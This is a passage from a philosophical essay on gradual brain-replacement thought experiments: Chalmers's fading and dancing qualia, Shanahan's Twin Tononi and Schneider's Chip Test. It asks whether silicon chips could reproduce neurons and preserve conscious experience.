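A volunteer might seem able to settle what chips do to experience by having the operation and reporting the result. Doctors discover most losses of sight by asking patients what they see and testing the answers, and surgeons could do the same with a patient who has a silicon visual cortex.

### Chalmers as his own subject

Chalmers considered this experiment in 1995, using the switch from his dancing qualia argument. Surgeons could in principle install the backup circuit in his own head, flip the switch and let him report what happened. He saw no point in doing it, because he already knew that he would say the apple had stayed the same shade of red, and that he would be more convinced than ever that organization determines experience. Chalmers wrote that this evidence would be "hard to seriously dispute", though not a proof.

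The volunteer's report that nothing has changed does not favour Chalmers's view over the identity theory. An observation favours one theory over another only if it is more likely on the first than on the second. Chalmers can predict the report because the silicon circuit sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the neural one. It sends those signals whether silicon produces an experience of red, of blue or none at all, so an identity theorist expects the same report. Similarly, a man who reads 70 kilograms on a bathroom scale that has jammed at 70 learns nothing about his weight, even if he does weigh 70 kilograms.

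The volunteer's judgment that nothing has changed compares two experiences, only one of which he is having at the time. He may still seem better placed than his audience, since he has the experience itself and they have only his word. Some philosophers, including Chalmers, hold that a person's judgment about a present experience can contain that very experience, which would guarantee that the judgment is accurate. But this guarantee would not extend to a comparison with an earlier experience.

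Reports from more volunteers would not help to show that consciousness survives the replacement. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines tiny robots that each attach to a neuron, learn to simulate it and take its place. He expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains who behave normally, few will seriously think that these people have lost consciousness. He also expects that calling them zombies will seem like calling people of another ethnicity or gender zombies. He may well be right about what people will believe, but a million people standing on scales with the same fault know no more about their weight than one does. The comparison with ethnicity also doesn't address the identity theorist's reason for doubt. She thinks that pain is a certain neural activity, which people of every ethnicity have and a silicon brain lacks.

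### A patient whose theory predicts that he should have faded

A volunteer who already accepts organizational invariance is easy to convince. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) uses a more resistant volunteer as its hypothetical patient, Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who developed integrated information theory.

Because the theory identifies experience with a system's causal structure, it requires a measure of how far the parts work as a whole. Tononi's measure, Φ (phi), is the information that the whole generates beyond what its parts generate separately. To calculate it, one divides the system where the division loses the least information and measures the loss. Suppose two switches each have two positions, and each always moves to the position the other has just had. Anyone who sees both switches can tell where both were a moment ago. If we cut the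 link between them, neither switch on its own carries any information about where it was, so all the information belonged to the pair. If each switch instead stays where it is, there is no link to cut and Φ is zero.

*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (Moon and Pae, 2018) points out that nothing in integrated information theory restricts consciousness to biological materials, so silicon chips are candidates too. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes the theory as potentially very liberal about machines, since it implies that engineers could easily design highly conscious ones. But two systems can have the same inputs and outputs while one has a high Φ and the other has none, because a system without feedback can imitate one that has it. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch argue that a conventional digital computer would feel nothing even if it simulated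 a human brain synapse by synapse. Each of its transistors depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine, so they expect the computer to break up into many small systems with a low Φ, whatever program it runs.

A supporter of the theory therefore agrees with the identity theorist that experience is something physical that a functional copy might lack, but does not think it is specifically neural. If the surgeons wired chips together as the neurons had been wired, the physical feedback loops might survive. Shanahan therefore has tiny robots send each neuron's incoming signals to an external computer and pass the computer's answers back. Once two connected neurons have both moved to the computer, the connection between them has moved too. By the end, the patient's brain is a program. According to the theory, his experience should have faded as the loops disappeared.

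Tononi does not know that this has happened. The resulting patient, whom Shanahan calls Twin Tononi, goes on defending the theory and insisting that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan revealing that his neurons are inactive and a computer produces everything he says. Shanahan gives him three options: he can reject the scan, deny that he is conscious, or drop his objection to functionalism. The scan is accurate, so he would be wrong to reject it. He is also unlikely to deny being conscious, since Tononi and Koch had called consciousness "the one fact I am absolutely certain of". Shanahan concludes that the twin will drop his objection, and that the original Tononi will have to say that his twin is wrong about being conscious.

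Twin Tononi cannot consistently believe that his brain is a digital simulation, that he is conscious and that no digital simulation is conscious, so he must give up at least one of these beliefs. But he has more options than Shanahan allows. He could still identify consciousness with integrated information and conclude that he had miscalculated Φ for computers. He could also say, without contradicting himself, that he feels nothing but keeps wanting to say otherwise, which would be accurate if the theory is true.

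He is unlikely to say it, though. The twin, like Joe when he sees his own scan, will react as the original would if someone showed him that scan by mistake. So we should expect him to change his mind whether or not he feels anything, and his doing so is no more evidence against the theory than Chalmers's report would be against the identity theory.

Shanahan then imagines a switch that shuts down the simulation and wakes the dormant neurons, after adjusting them to reflect whatever the patient has learned in the meantime. Someone tortures Twin Tononi and then flips the switch. Tononi remembers the agony and complains. When he learns that the simulation was running during the torture, he can say that his memories are false and he felt nothing at the time, but that having such memories is horrible enough. Shanahan accepts that this is consistent, and offers him $10,000 to go through it again,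 this time with the memory erased before the neurons wake. According to the theory, Tononi would feel nothing and remember nothing, so he should take the money. Shanahan doubts that even the most dedicated and impoverished supporter would do so.

A supporter could refuse and still be sincere. Suppose he is 95 per cent confident in his theory and would not agree to real torture for less than $1 million. He would then want at least $50,000 to accept a 5 per cent chance of real torture, which is five times Shanahan's offer. An identity theorist could decline for the same reason.

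The torture case also undermines another version of the experiment, in which a volunteer lives in silicon for a week, returns to his own neurons and reports as an ordinary human being. The simulation forms his memories of that week, and they are the memories he would have had if his neurons had been working all along.

Shanahan also argues more generally that someone's claim to know that she is conscious ought to depend on her being conscious. But nobody says "I am conscious" because she has measured her own Φ, and Tononi and his twin say it for matching reasons that don't involve Φ. Shanahan admits that functionalists have a similar problem, since people can't access their brain's functional organization either. He responds by denying that "I am conscious" is a claim that needs support, and compares it to a magician stepping out of a box and shouting "Ta da!" If he is right, a volunteer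 who says it is not giving evidence, and we would have to decide how to regard her by examining her and spending time with her.

### Chips that might not work

Chalmers and Shanahan both assume that the replacements work perfectly, so they know in advance what the patient will say. Susan Schneider's (2016) Chip Test does not assume this. Schneider imagines surgeons gradually replacing parts of an awake patient's brain with microchips, including an area responsible for some aspect of the patient's consciousness. If the patient loses part of her visual field, she will probably notice, and this would be a sign that the chip is made of the wrong material. If engineers tried for years and never made a chip that worked, perhaps we should conclude that the material cannot support consciousness. If the chips do work, the material is suitable in principle, although a machine made of it might still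 lack the right organization.

Schneider thinks it is probably a mistake to assume that real chips will be functional isomorphs of the neurons they replace. They may be faster, or only rough copies. Her patient could therefore report a loss, which Chalmers's patient could not.

A report of lost vision would not show that the silicon was at fault. If the patient says that part of her vision has gone, the areas of her brain that produce speech must be in a different state from before, presumably because the chip has not sent them the signals the neurons used to send. A functionalist will blame the missing signals, as he would after a stroke. If the chip does send the right signals, the patient will say that nothing has changed, as an identity theorist would expect.

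A more interesting result would be patients reporting a loss even though the chip matched their neurons on every signal that anyone could measure. Either the engineers would have overlooked something that neurons do to one another, or experience would affect the brain in some way that does not show up in its signals. Neither Chalmers nor a strict identity theorist expects this.

Schneider considers whether someone could build a "sham qualia chip" that misleads the patient. She replies that systematically fooling a person about her visual experience would take a great deal of extra engineering. Scientists would probably try to build a genuine substitute first, and we would know about the sham because someone would have had to design it. The exception would be a "zombie dictatorship", and she playfully proposes a global ban on sham chips. In a response published with her post, Schwitzgebel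 said he was not sure a sham chip would be harder to make than a genuine one.

### Why the intermediate patients are no better as witnesses

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021) develop this doubt in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, where they argue that the Chip Test has an "audience problem". The people who need such a test would not believe a fully silicon patient who said she was conscious, and the test ends with such a patient. Its only advantage over replacing the whole brain at once is that the surgeons can question her along the way, so the sceptic needs a reason to believe her earlier answers but not her last.

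Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that the sceptic has no reason to trust the patients' reports that nothing has changed, whatever she thinks introspection is. If she thinks that introspection requires a real experience, then a final patient without experience only produces words that sound like introspection. The patients shortly before the final one have nearly the same brain, and may be doing the same. If the sceptic thinks introspection can be mistaken, then the final patient may be introspecting and getting it wrong, and so may the others. Someone who already believes the final patient's report doesn't need the test.

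Schneider trusts the early patients because replacing one small part of a brain is unlikely to abolish intelligence or consciousness. Udell and Schwitzgebel's main example shows why this isn't enough. It uses the crude model of introspection that Schwitzgebel later applied to dancing qualia, but here the chip replaces the area that normally produces thirst. Since the chip responds to the biological introspection module as the neurons would have, the patient checks carefully and reports that she is still thirsty. She would report this whether the silicon produced thirst or no experience at all.

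This also answers Schneider's point about sham chips. If silicon cannot produce experience, an engineer who honestly tries to copy what a brain area does will make a sham chip without knowing it.

Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest that the test might still be useful to supporters of integrated information theory. A brain replaced all at once might behave normally while working very differently inside, for example without feedback, and a gradual procedure might reveal this. But Shanahan's surgery is also gradual, and his patient reports nothing unusual as every feedback loop in his brain disappears. A supporter of the theory would learn more from examining the hardware than from questioning the patient.

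### The same objection to fading qualia

Chalmers's argument about Joe is a thought experiment, but it too depends on whether a half-replaced person is right about his experience. Schwitzgebel's blog post *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) adapts the earlier criticism to this argument.

1. The argument is for someone who has not decided whether Robot is conscious. When Robot says that it sees vivid red, she does not simply believe it.
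2. A brain with a single neuron left says the same things as Robot and is almost identical to it. It would be odd to believe that brain and not Robot.
3. If experience fades, it has probably gone well before that point. So choose two brains close together somewhere in the middle of the series. The later one is unconscious if Robot is, while the earlier one might have some faded experience left.
4. She should be as doubtful about what the later brain says as she is about Robot.
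5. The earlier brain is only slightly different, so it is unclear why she should be confident that it is right.
6. She trusts Dave and doubts Robot. She could extend her trust along the series from one end or her doubt from the other, and nothing in the set-up tells her how far to extend either.
7. Chalmers needs her to trust the brains in which the fading would occur.

The fifth step resembles the heap-of-sand argument, since someone who kept extending her doubt by small differences would end up doubting Dave. But Schwitzgebel uses the similarity between neighbours only to show that she has no better reason to extend her trust than her doubt. He does not claim that she should doubt Dave.

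Chalmers has an answer to the fifth step that does not rely on Joe's word. His premise about rational beings covers only conscious ones, so it applies to Joe but not to Robot if Robot feels nothing. If one of two neighbouring brains is conscious and the other is not, the premise applies only to the conscious one, even if they differ very little physically. An undecided reader can therefore consistently doubt Robot and trust Joe.

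She lacks a reason to think that the premise holds for conscious beings whose brains are partly silicon. Block made a similar complaint about the ordinary cases that support the premise. The thirst example strengthens the complaint because it shows how a conscious, rational person could be mistaken. Joe would be mistaken in the same way if his silicon visual cortex produced no experience of red, so anyone who takes that possibility seriously should take his mistake equally seriously.

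### Whether the argument fails or only fails to persuade

An argument with true premises can still fail to persuade anyone who is undecided. If silicon supports experience, Joe sees bright red, he is right to say so, and Chalmers's premise about rational beings is true of him. Schwitzgebel's objection concerns whether someone who does not yet know if silicon supports experience is entitled to rely on that premise, and it does not show that the premise is false.

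The argument can still make her reconsider. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Robot feels nothing, but only a 5 per cent chance that there could be anyone like Joe. If Chalmers is right that experience would have to fade on the way to an unconscious Robot, these estimates are inconsistent, because an unconscious Robot would mean that someone like Joe is possible. She has to lower the first figure or raise the second, and Chalmers expects her to lower the first. But if she based the 5 per cent only on what she knows about ordinary people, without considering what a silicon visual cortex would do to introspection, she can reasonably raise it to 50.

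She should lower the first figure instead if she has other grounds for thinking that a rational being could never be so wrong. Some philosophers hold that having an experience always puts a person in a position to know about it. If that is true of every possible conscious being, Joe cannot make his mistake, and a theory about chips has no mistake to explain. But this principle is as controversial as the identity theory, and anyone who rejects the possibility of Joe because of it is not relying on the cases we know.

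The objection therefore defeats Chalmers's claim to have broken the stand-off over whether silicon could be conscious, but it is not evidence that silicon lacks experience. Schwitzgebel agrees with Chalmers's conclusion for a different reason. He thinks there are probably many alien species with sophisticated behavior and very different bodies, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were among the few made of the right stuff to be conscious. He also grants that it is more elegant to treat Dave, Joe and Robot alike, as conscious beings who are right about their experience. An undecided reader can give that elegance some weight, but she is undecided partly because she suspects that the truth may be less elegant.

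## Can a chip do everything a neuron does?

Nearly all the thought experiments discussed so far stipulate that the chips do exactly what the neurons did. Schneider was unusual in allowing that real chips might be only rough copies. If no chip could do everything a neuron does, there would be no series of functional isomorphs leading from Dave to Robot, and an identity theorist would not have to say what it is like to be Joe. Whether a chip could do everything a neuron does depends on what counts as something a neuron does.

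### Two meanings of "the same job"

Suppose a violin maker replaces a violin's wooden parts, one at a time, with plastic parts that do the same job. If the job is only to hold the strings at the right height and tension, the plastic violin may sound quite different. It is bound to sound the same if the job includes everything that affects the sound, but nobody has shown that plastic can do that job.

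Defenders of the replacement argument face a similar choice about what counts as a neuron's job, and neither option gives an identity theorist a reason to change her mind. If a chip only has to turn the same inputs into the same outputs as the neuron, perhaps it can do the job. But to infer that experience survives, one has to assume that nothing else about the neuron matters to experience, which functionalists believe and identity theorists deny. If the job includes everything about a neuron that might matter to experience, then experience certainly survives when chips do it. But an identity theorist will say that they can't, because being a living cell may be one of the things that matter.

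Block's complaint that the argument begs the question is fair against its simplest version, which Seth (2025) presents in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. If replacing one brain cell makes no difference to a person's consciousness, why should replacing a hundred, or all of them? Someone who answers that it shouldn't, because the new cells work like the old ones, has assumed that the same function brings the same experience, which is what the argument is meant to show.

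Chalmers's own argument adds the claim that no rational, conscious being could be as wrong about its experience as Joe would be. A person could accept this claim without being a functionalist, so Chalmers does not assume his conclusion outright. But the known cases that support the claim all involve people with neurons. An identity theorist who doubts that experience would survive a change of material will doubt, for the same reason, that accurate introspection would.

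Chalmers requires the chips to match neurons in enough detail to determine everything a person is disposed to do. In his later book *Reality+*, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, Chalmers writes that a perfect simulation will include any physical process that "makes a difference in how the brain functions". So chips have to copy much more than when neurons fire, but they need not copy a process that affects only what Dave feels.

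An identity theorist can therefore say that experience depends on a process of that kind, but then she has to defend the possibility of Joe's mistake or find a way around it. Or she can say that only neurons could do everything Chalmers requires. Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* similarly sorts biological naturalists by whether they think computers would fall short in what they can do or only in how they do it.

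### Signals that do not travel by wire

The first chip in Chalmers's series needs converters to interact with the living neurons around it, but neighbouring chips exchange digital signals directly. This works best if each neuron affects only certain other neurons, at certain junctions.

Real neurons also communicate in less orderly ways. Some release nitric oxide, a gas whose molecules are so small and nonpolar that they spread equally in all directions, whatever cells are in the way (*Structure based models of NO diffusion in the nervous system*). Cao (2022) uses nitric oxide as one of many examples in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*. According to Seth, her point is that a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places.

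Block had mentioned similar difficulties in his reply to Tye, in a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes. Transmitters seep slowly into the fluid around the cells, and many kinds of molecule pass directly from one neuron to the next through channels called gap junctions. Block thought it might be difficult or impossible to simulate such mechanisms in real time and in a small space, but he set these difficulties aside for the sake of argument.

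Cao adds that the neuron may not be the right unit to replace. A dendrite or group of dendrites can spike and release transmitter locally, with hardly any effect on the rest of the cell. Astrocytes, a kind of glial cell, directly control some of a fruit fly's behavior, including its startle response. A neuron's output also includes the changes it makes to itself, since these alter how it responds later.

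Some of a neuron's signals also depend on how it stays alive. Seth cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, who found that some spikes protect the neuron against a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A chip has no such build-up, but other neurons respond to these protective spikes as they do to any others. To keep those neurons behaving the same way, the chip would have to compute when a living cell would have needed protection and produce a spike then.

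Cao attributes this interdependence to natural selection, which uses whatever is available, so the parts of a brain come to depend on one another in ways that an engineer would avoid. Seth gives an example of this in silicon. Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on natural selection to configure reprogrammable chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting configurations relied on how far certain components were from the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, a problem Thompson tried to overcome by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. A copy made only from the circuit diagram of one of these chips probably wouldn't work.

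These examples make the surgeons' task much harder, but they don't show that it is impossible. By Chalmers's definition, the chips must copy any effect that changes what Dave does, and once somebody has described the effect, an engineer can try to copy it. Cao has a stronger argument, which is that a chip might be too slow or too large to replace a neuron. Simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. She suggests that even if a computer could in principle simulate everything in a neuron, the laws of nature might prevent it from doing so in the time and space available.

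The chips may not have to simulate proteins if they can reproduce the proteins' effects on the rest of the brain more simply. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares living systems to a tornado, which keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes. If the patterns that matter to the mind are like the spiral, a chip could reproduce them without tracking every molecule. Cao doubts that anybody will find such patterns for a whole mind, but she is more hopeful about narrow abilities, which depend on fewer details.

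### A tenth of a millisecond

Very small errors can add up. If surgeons replace a chain of ten neurons with chips that each respond 0.1 milliseconds late, a signal passing through the chain comes out 1 millisecond late. Francis Crick and Christof Koch, among others, linked consciousness to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles per second. Each cycle lasts about 25 milliseconds, so the signal would be late by about 4 per cent of a cycle.

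If every signal in the brain were delayed by the same amount, signals that belong together would still arrive together. The timing problem is worst midway through the surgery, when a signal that has passed through ten chips and one that has passed through ten neurons reach the same point a millisecond apart.

Electronic components are much faster than neurons, so an engineer can remove the average delay by adjusting each chip. The remaining timing errors will be early as often as late, so they will partly cancel out. If they are independent, the typical error of the whole chain grows with the square root of its length.

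| Chain | Each chip's error | Shift in the output | Share of a 40 Hz cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 chips | Always 0.1 ms late | 1 ms | 4% |
| 10 chips | Typically 0.1 ms, early or late | About 0.3 ms | About 1.3% |
| 100 chips | Always 0.1 ms late | 10 ms | 40% |
| 100 chips | Typically 0.1 ms, early or late | About 1 ms | About 4% |

No adjustment removes the timing error completely, so Godfrey-Smith thinks it makes no sense to ask how accurate a perfect duplicate's timing would have to be. Functional similarity comes in degrees. If a process lasts a millisecond longer, the system is working slightly differently, and if that process is the basis of an experience, the experience is slightly different too. As the surgeons replace more neurons, he expects small differences to accumulate in the brain and in behavior. He concludes that there is no reason to believe experience is unaffected,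 and that the change could include "all sorts of transformation and fading".

An identity theorist should be careful with this argument, because she also has to decide how finely to describe the brain. If activity stopped being N whenever its timing changed by a millisecond, Dave would never have the same kind of headache twice, and no two people would have the same kind of pain. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, whom Cao discusses, complained in 1999 that philosophers describe mental states loosely and brains in detail. If we describe brains as loosely as we use the word "pain", a human brain and an octopus's have a good deal in common, whereas the pains differ as much as the brains do once we describe both in detail.

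This helps an identity theorist who wants to say that people and octopuses share a kind of pain. But a description loose enough to cover an octopus is unlikely to exclude Robot just because one of its signals is a millisecond late. To exclude Robot, she needs a difference in kind, such as the fact that Robot's parts are not cells, and then her case no longer depends on the timing.

### Waves across the brain

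Godfrey-Smith points out that nervous systems combine two kinds of activity, and he conjectures that this combination is crucial to felt experience. Neurons influence particular other neurons across synapses, and there are also large rhythms, the "brain waves" that doctors record from the scalp. The rhythms come partly from ions moving across cell membranes in quantities too small to make a neuron fire. A chip that copied only a neuron's spikes would contribute nothing to them.

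He draws some of his evidence from work on fruit flies in Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory. In early experiments, the researchers moved a shape through a fly's field of view and recorded brain activity at 20 to 30 cycles per second. This activity varied in strength depending on whether the researchers had linked the shape with a reward, and it was much weaker when the fly was in a sleep-like state. A slower brain wave did not change in these ways.

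In a later experiment, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed a fly two objects that flickered at different rates, so they could tell from its brain activity which one it was attending to. Flies normally prefer the larger object. The researchers used light to switch on a reward circuit in the fly's brain while it looked at the smaller one. Afterwards the fly attended to the smaller object more often, and its fast rhythm synchronized with that object's flicker.

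These results link the rhythms to attention in a brain of roughly 200,000 neurons, but they help an identity theorist less than she might hope. If the rhythms help a brain select one object over another, they affect what the animal does, and Chalmers will reply that the replacement chips must produce them too. If they don't affect what the animal does, chips could omit them without changing anyone's behavior. In that case, if experience depends on the rhythms, Joe is possible, and someone has to defend the claim that he could be mistaken about his own experience.

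Godfrey-Smith thinks that an artificial system with large, diffuse patterns of activity like a brain's might be conscious, even if it were made of different materials from ours. He also thinks that people may well be able to build one. He objects to the idea that an ordinary computer could be conscious, because it would model these patterns without having them.

Block has raised a difficulty for Godfrey-Smith. Modern electric lights expose us all day to flicker at various frequencies, which might disturb the brain's rhythms. If those rhythms matter so much to experience, it's odd that the lights have no obvious effect on it. Godfrey-Smith's published answer is "Good question."

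### Mechanisms and materials

In "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026), Block argues that theories of consciousness too often consider only the roles that brain states fill, and ignore the possibility that what fills those roles matters. The processes that carry out the brain's computations, which he calls subcomputational, may be necessary for experience. His main candidate is still the brain's alternation between electrical and chemical signals.

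In an interview about the paper with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block supported this suggestion with the example of comb jellies, a very old group of sea animals whose nervous system seems to be almost purely electrical during at least one stage of life. More complex animals, including us, evolved from animals with electrochemical nervous systems and not from comb jellies. Block called the idea speculative and said the evidence about early animals was changing.

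Even if the history is right, learning may explain why nervous systems use chemical synapses. Godfrey-Smith suggests that a purely electrical nervous system would be fast but hard to rewire through experience, and that chemical synapses suit such rewiring well. An animal that learns better can lead a more complicated life, whether or not the chemistry gives it conscious experience. He also says he doesn't yet see how alternating between electrical and chemical signals would help explain conscious experience, as opposed to being a sensible way to design a brain.

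Block told Carroll that he thinks the mechanism counts, whereas Seth thinks the material does, so Block does not claim that only flesh can be conscious. Neurons use ions such as potassium and calcium, but perhaps other ions, or even some form of silicon, could do the same work. Block accepted Carroll's comparison with an abacus, which adds by a different process from an electronic calculator. On Block's view the process could be important, but replacing a wooden abacus with an iron one would change nothing that counts. He does not claim to know that the mechanisms matter. Later in the interview he said that we could judge whether an alien is conscious by its computations or by the mechanisms beneath them, that we have no reason to favour either basis, and that he put the odds at 50 per cent for each.

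The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) raises a difficulty for Block. Anything that realizes a function also has a smaller function of its own. For example, a transmitter molecule matters to a neuron because of what it makes the neuron do. So perhaps Block and the functionalists disagree only about how finely to describe the brain's functions. Block's answer, as the post summarizes it, is that finer and finer descriptions must eventually reach something that isn't a computation. That seems right, but it does not explain why experience should depend on what lies at that level.

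If a strict identity theorist accepts Block's proposal and identifies pain with an electrochemical mechanism, her theory is clear, and it implies that Chalmers's digital Robot is not in pain. But it also implies that a patient would still have headaches after surgeons replaced every neuron with an artificial electrochemical cell, so the theorist could no longer say that pain requires neurons.

### What engineers have built

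In "Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks" (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London measured the complexity of one neuron's responses. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a detailed computer model of a large cortical cell would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this. When the researchers removed one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the model, a single hidden layer was enough. The result gives Chalmers some support, since a network did learn to predict the cell's firing. But it learned only the cell's electrical behavior, and it copied a simulated cell rather than a living one.

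In "Optimal solid state neurons" (2019), Abu-Hassan, Nogaret and colleagues built analog circuits whose parts stand for the ion channels in a cell's membrane. They tuned the circuits using recordings from two kinds of neuron, one from the hippocampus and one that helps to control breathing. The circuits responded to a wide range of injected currents almost exactly as the cells did, using about 140 nanowatts of power.

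In 2000, Szűcs and colleagues connected an electronic neuron to living cells from the small circuit that produces one of the lobster's stomach rhythms. When the cells had lost their normal rhythm, the electronic neuron restored it. The connection was electrical and ran in both directions, like a gap junction, but it could not pass molecules between cells. This is much like the first step in Chalmers's series, where one electronic cell is placed among living ones and the circuit works as before.

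Devices can also exchange chemicals with cells. In *A chemically mediated artificial neuron* (summarized in NTU's *Nature Electronics Paper*, 2022), Wang, Wang and colleagues describe a device that detects dopamine with a carbon-based sensor and also releases it. The device therefore has both converters that Chalmers's first chip needs, at least for one of the many chemicals that neurons use.

Several newer devices imitate neurons more closely than ordinary circuits do. USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* describes one that generates its electrical pulse by moving silver ions through an oxide. It takes up the space of one transistor, while earlier designs needed tens or hundreds. Refractor reports that a team connected an artificial neuron to beating human heart cells, and the device detected the change in their activity when the researchers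 added the drug norepinephrine. Loughborough University's *Scientists create artificial neuron that can mimic different parts of the brain* describes a single device that can behave like cells from several brain regions. Northwestern Engineering's *Scientists ‘Mimic Real Biological Processes’ Using Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that engineers there joined organic artificial neurons to artificial touch receptors and synapses to make a complete sense of touch.

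Each of these devices does some of what a neuron does. One matches its electrical responses, another handles one of its transmitters, and another works at roughly its size. A replacement would have to do all of this in one cell-sized package, and also rewire itself, respond to diffusing gases, and fire when a living cell would have fired to protect itself. The devices show that these are separate engineering problems and that people have made progress on several of them, which makes it hard to believe that a law of nature prevents anything but a neuron from doing the whole job.

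The silver ions are also a useful test of Block's distinction. A neuron uses potassium, sodium and calcium to produce a pulse, and the USC device uses silver in a broadly similar way. The device has at least part of what matters if the mechanism counts, but none of it if the material does.

### Chalmers's replies

Chalmers anticipated the objection that silicon might be unable to do what neurons do. His principle of invariance applies only to systems that share a conscious system's organization, so neither a silicon brain that fails to reproduce that organization nor Searle's paralyzed patient is a counterexample. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with invariance, because she denies only that very different materials could share the organization.

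This reply saves the principle but gives up the argument against the identity theory. As Mogensen also notes, invariance could hold even if the laws of nature allow no conscious systems without neurons, glia and the like.

If only neurons can fill the roles that neurons fill, the right organization and the right neural activity occur together in every possible patient, so the identity theorist would avoid refutation but gain no evidence. Cao, who defends a kind of functionalism, remarks that a functionalist and an identity theorist might agree about which actual systems have minds, but for different reasons. A keynote abstract from ESPP (2026), the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, goes further and proposes that biological naturalism is best understood as the view that role and realizer can't be separated at all in living, conscious beings. If so, there may be no discoverable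 answer to whether the experience is the role or the realizer.

Chalmers has a second reply, to people who say that replacement is impossible for some practical reason, such as a lack of room in the skull. He says that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary if invariance held for them and failed for the rest.

An identity theorist might answer that all such pairs consist of neurons, perhaps of slightly different types. But this commits her to the very strong claim that nothing except a neuron, whatever its material or design, could do a neuron's job. Cao's and Godfrey-Smith's examples don't support such a strong claim. Godfrey-Smith expects that something sufficiently brain-like might be built, and Seth thinks that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. Seth is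 right that we learn little about our world by "just imagining" what its laws forbid. But he has given reasons to think that copying a brain in silicon is very difficult, not that any law forbids it.

The third reply concerns small errors. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers wrote that for duplicating our cognitive abilities, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". He reminded Godfrey-Smith of the passage after a talk in 2023. Biological processes are noisy, so a neuron's responses to the same input vary within a band. If a chip's response falls within that band, it has done something the neuron might have done.

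A chip's response times must have the same average and spread as the neuron's, not just fall within the same limits. Suppose a neuron responds after 10 milliseconds on average, and is equally likely to respond at any moment between 9 and 11. A chip that always responds after 10.9 milliseconds stays within those limits, but ten such chips in a row take 109 milliseconds, whereas ten neurons nearly always take between 95 and 105. An engineer can match both the average and the spread by having the chip vary its timing at random.

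With that correction, the reply works fairly well for the chips that were 0.1 milliseconds late. Ten of them take 101 milliseconds on average, which is well within the range of times that ten neurons might take. An observer who timed one signal could not tell whether it had passed through the chips or the neurons, but she could if she averaged the times of a hundred signals.

Godfrey-Smith answers that the noise is an important feature of how living systems work. A neuron's normal activity also constantly changes the rules it follows. A chip might match the neuron on any one occasion and still come to behave differently over a lifetime, because each small difference affects what happens next. He therefore counts the noise as another functional difference between living and artificial systems, and rejects the argument that it makes a rough match good enough for a duplicate.

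Godfrey-Smith is right that comparing single responses is not enough. But noise would also make two exact copies of Dave's brain drift apart, and nobody thinks that one of them would lose its experience as a result. So the chip only has to change in ways that the neuron might have. Its designers would have to copy how the neuron's rules develop as well as the rules themselves. Godfrey-Smith has shown why this is a much bigger job, but he would need a further argument to show that no chip could do it.

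### Whether the patient would notice

If chips never perfectly duplicate neurons, Dave's behavior will change slightly during the surgery. An identity theorist might hope that this change lets Dave notice his experience fading, in which case he would never be as badly mistaken as Joe.

Discussing the switch in the dancing qualia argument, Godfrey-Smith writes that whatever it means to say you would not notice the differences from the inside, they will be visible from the outside. Someone with good enough instruments could detect that the silicon circuit's signals arrive a little late. This timing difference would show that the circuits are not exact duplicates, but not whether the apple now looks blue.

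Dave is in a worse position than she is. Suppose the chips make him a millisecond slower to remark on the bright red uniforms. His reaction times vary by much more than that from one moment to the next, so he won't notice. Even if he did, he would notice only that he had become slower. To notice that the uniforms were growing dim, he would have to stop judging that they are bright, and a slight delay in reaching a judgment does not change the judgment.

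The errors might become large enough to matter. If the brain's rhythms broke down, for example, Dave would presumably find it hard to attend to the game. He might say that everything looked faint or far away, and eventually he might stop answering. But this would be like falling asleep, which Chalmers mentioned as a case where experience and functioning fade together. A functionalist would predict the same thing, so Dave's complaints would not help anybody decide between functionalism and the identity theory.

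Seth says that if the system behaves differently, inside and out, we have no reason to suppose that its consciousness stays the same. He is right, but a small difference in behavior makes only a small difference in experience easier to accept. Suppose that when the surgeons are halfway through, Dave functions 99 per cent as well as before, while his headache has faded from agony to a twinge. He still says that his head is throbbing, and he is wrong. Dave's functioning would have to decline as much as his experience at every stage to avoid any case like Joe's.

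This might happen on Godfrey-Smith's theory, because the patterns of activity that he connects with experience also help to control attention. A strict identity theorist has no reason to expect it. She thinks that how much experience remains depends on how many neurons remain, or on which ones, while how well the patient functions depends on the quality of the chips. If the chips were crude, Dave would complain early in the surgery and perhaps collapse before the end. As the chips improved, he would have less to complain about despite losing just as many neurons, and the people in the middle of the series would be more and more like Joe.

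## The report "I see bright red": what causes it and what it refers to

Suppose the chips do everything neurons do that affects what a person says and does. A player in a red shirt scores, and Dave, Joe and Robot all say "I see bright red." An identity theorist thinks Dave is right and Robot is wrong. If Joe's experience has faded, he is wrong too. But all three say the same words, so a critic can ask what Dave's experience had to do with his saying them. One can also ask whether the three speakers mean the same thing by "bright red".

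### The charge that experience is idle

Let N be the neural activity that an identity theorist identifies with Dave's experience of bright red, and let S be the matching activity in Robot's chips. N causes Dave to say "I see bright red", and S causes Robot to say it. The critic concludes that the report depends only on what N and S have in common. N is an experience and S is not, but that difference has no effect on what anyone says. If the same is true of everything else people do, the identity theory leads to epiphenomenalism.

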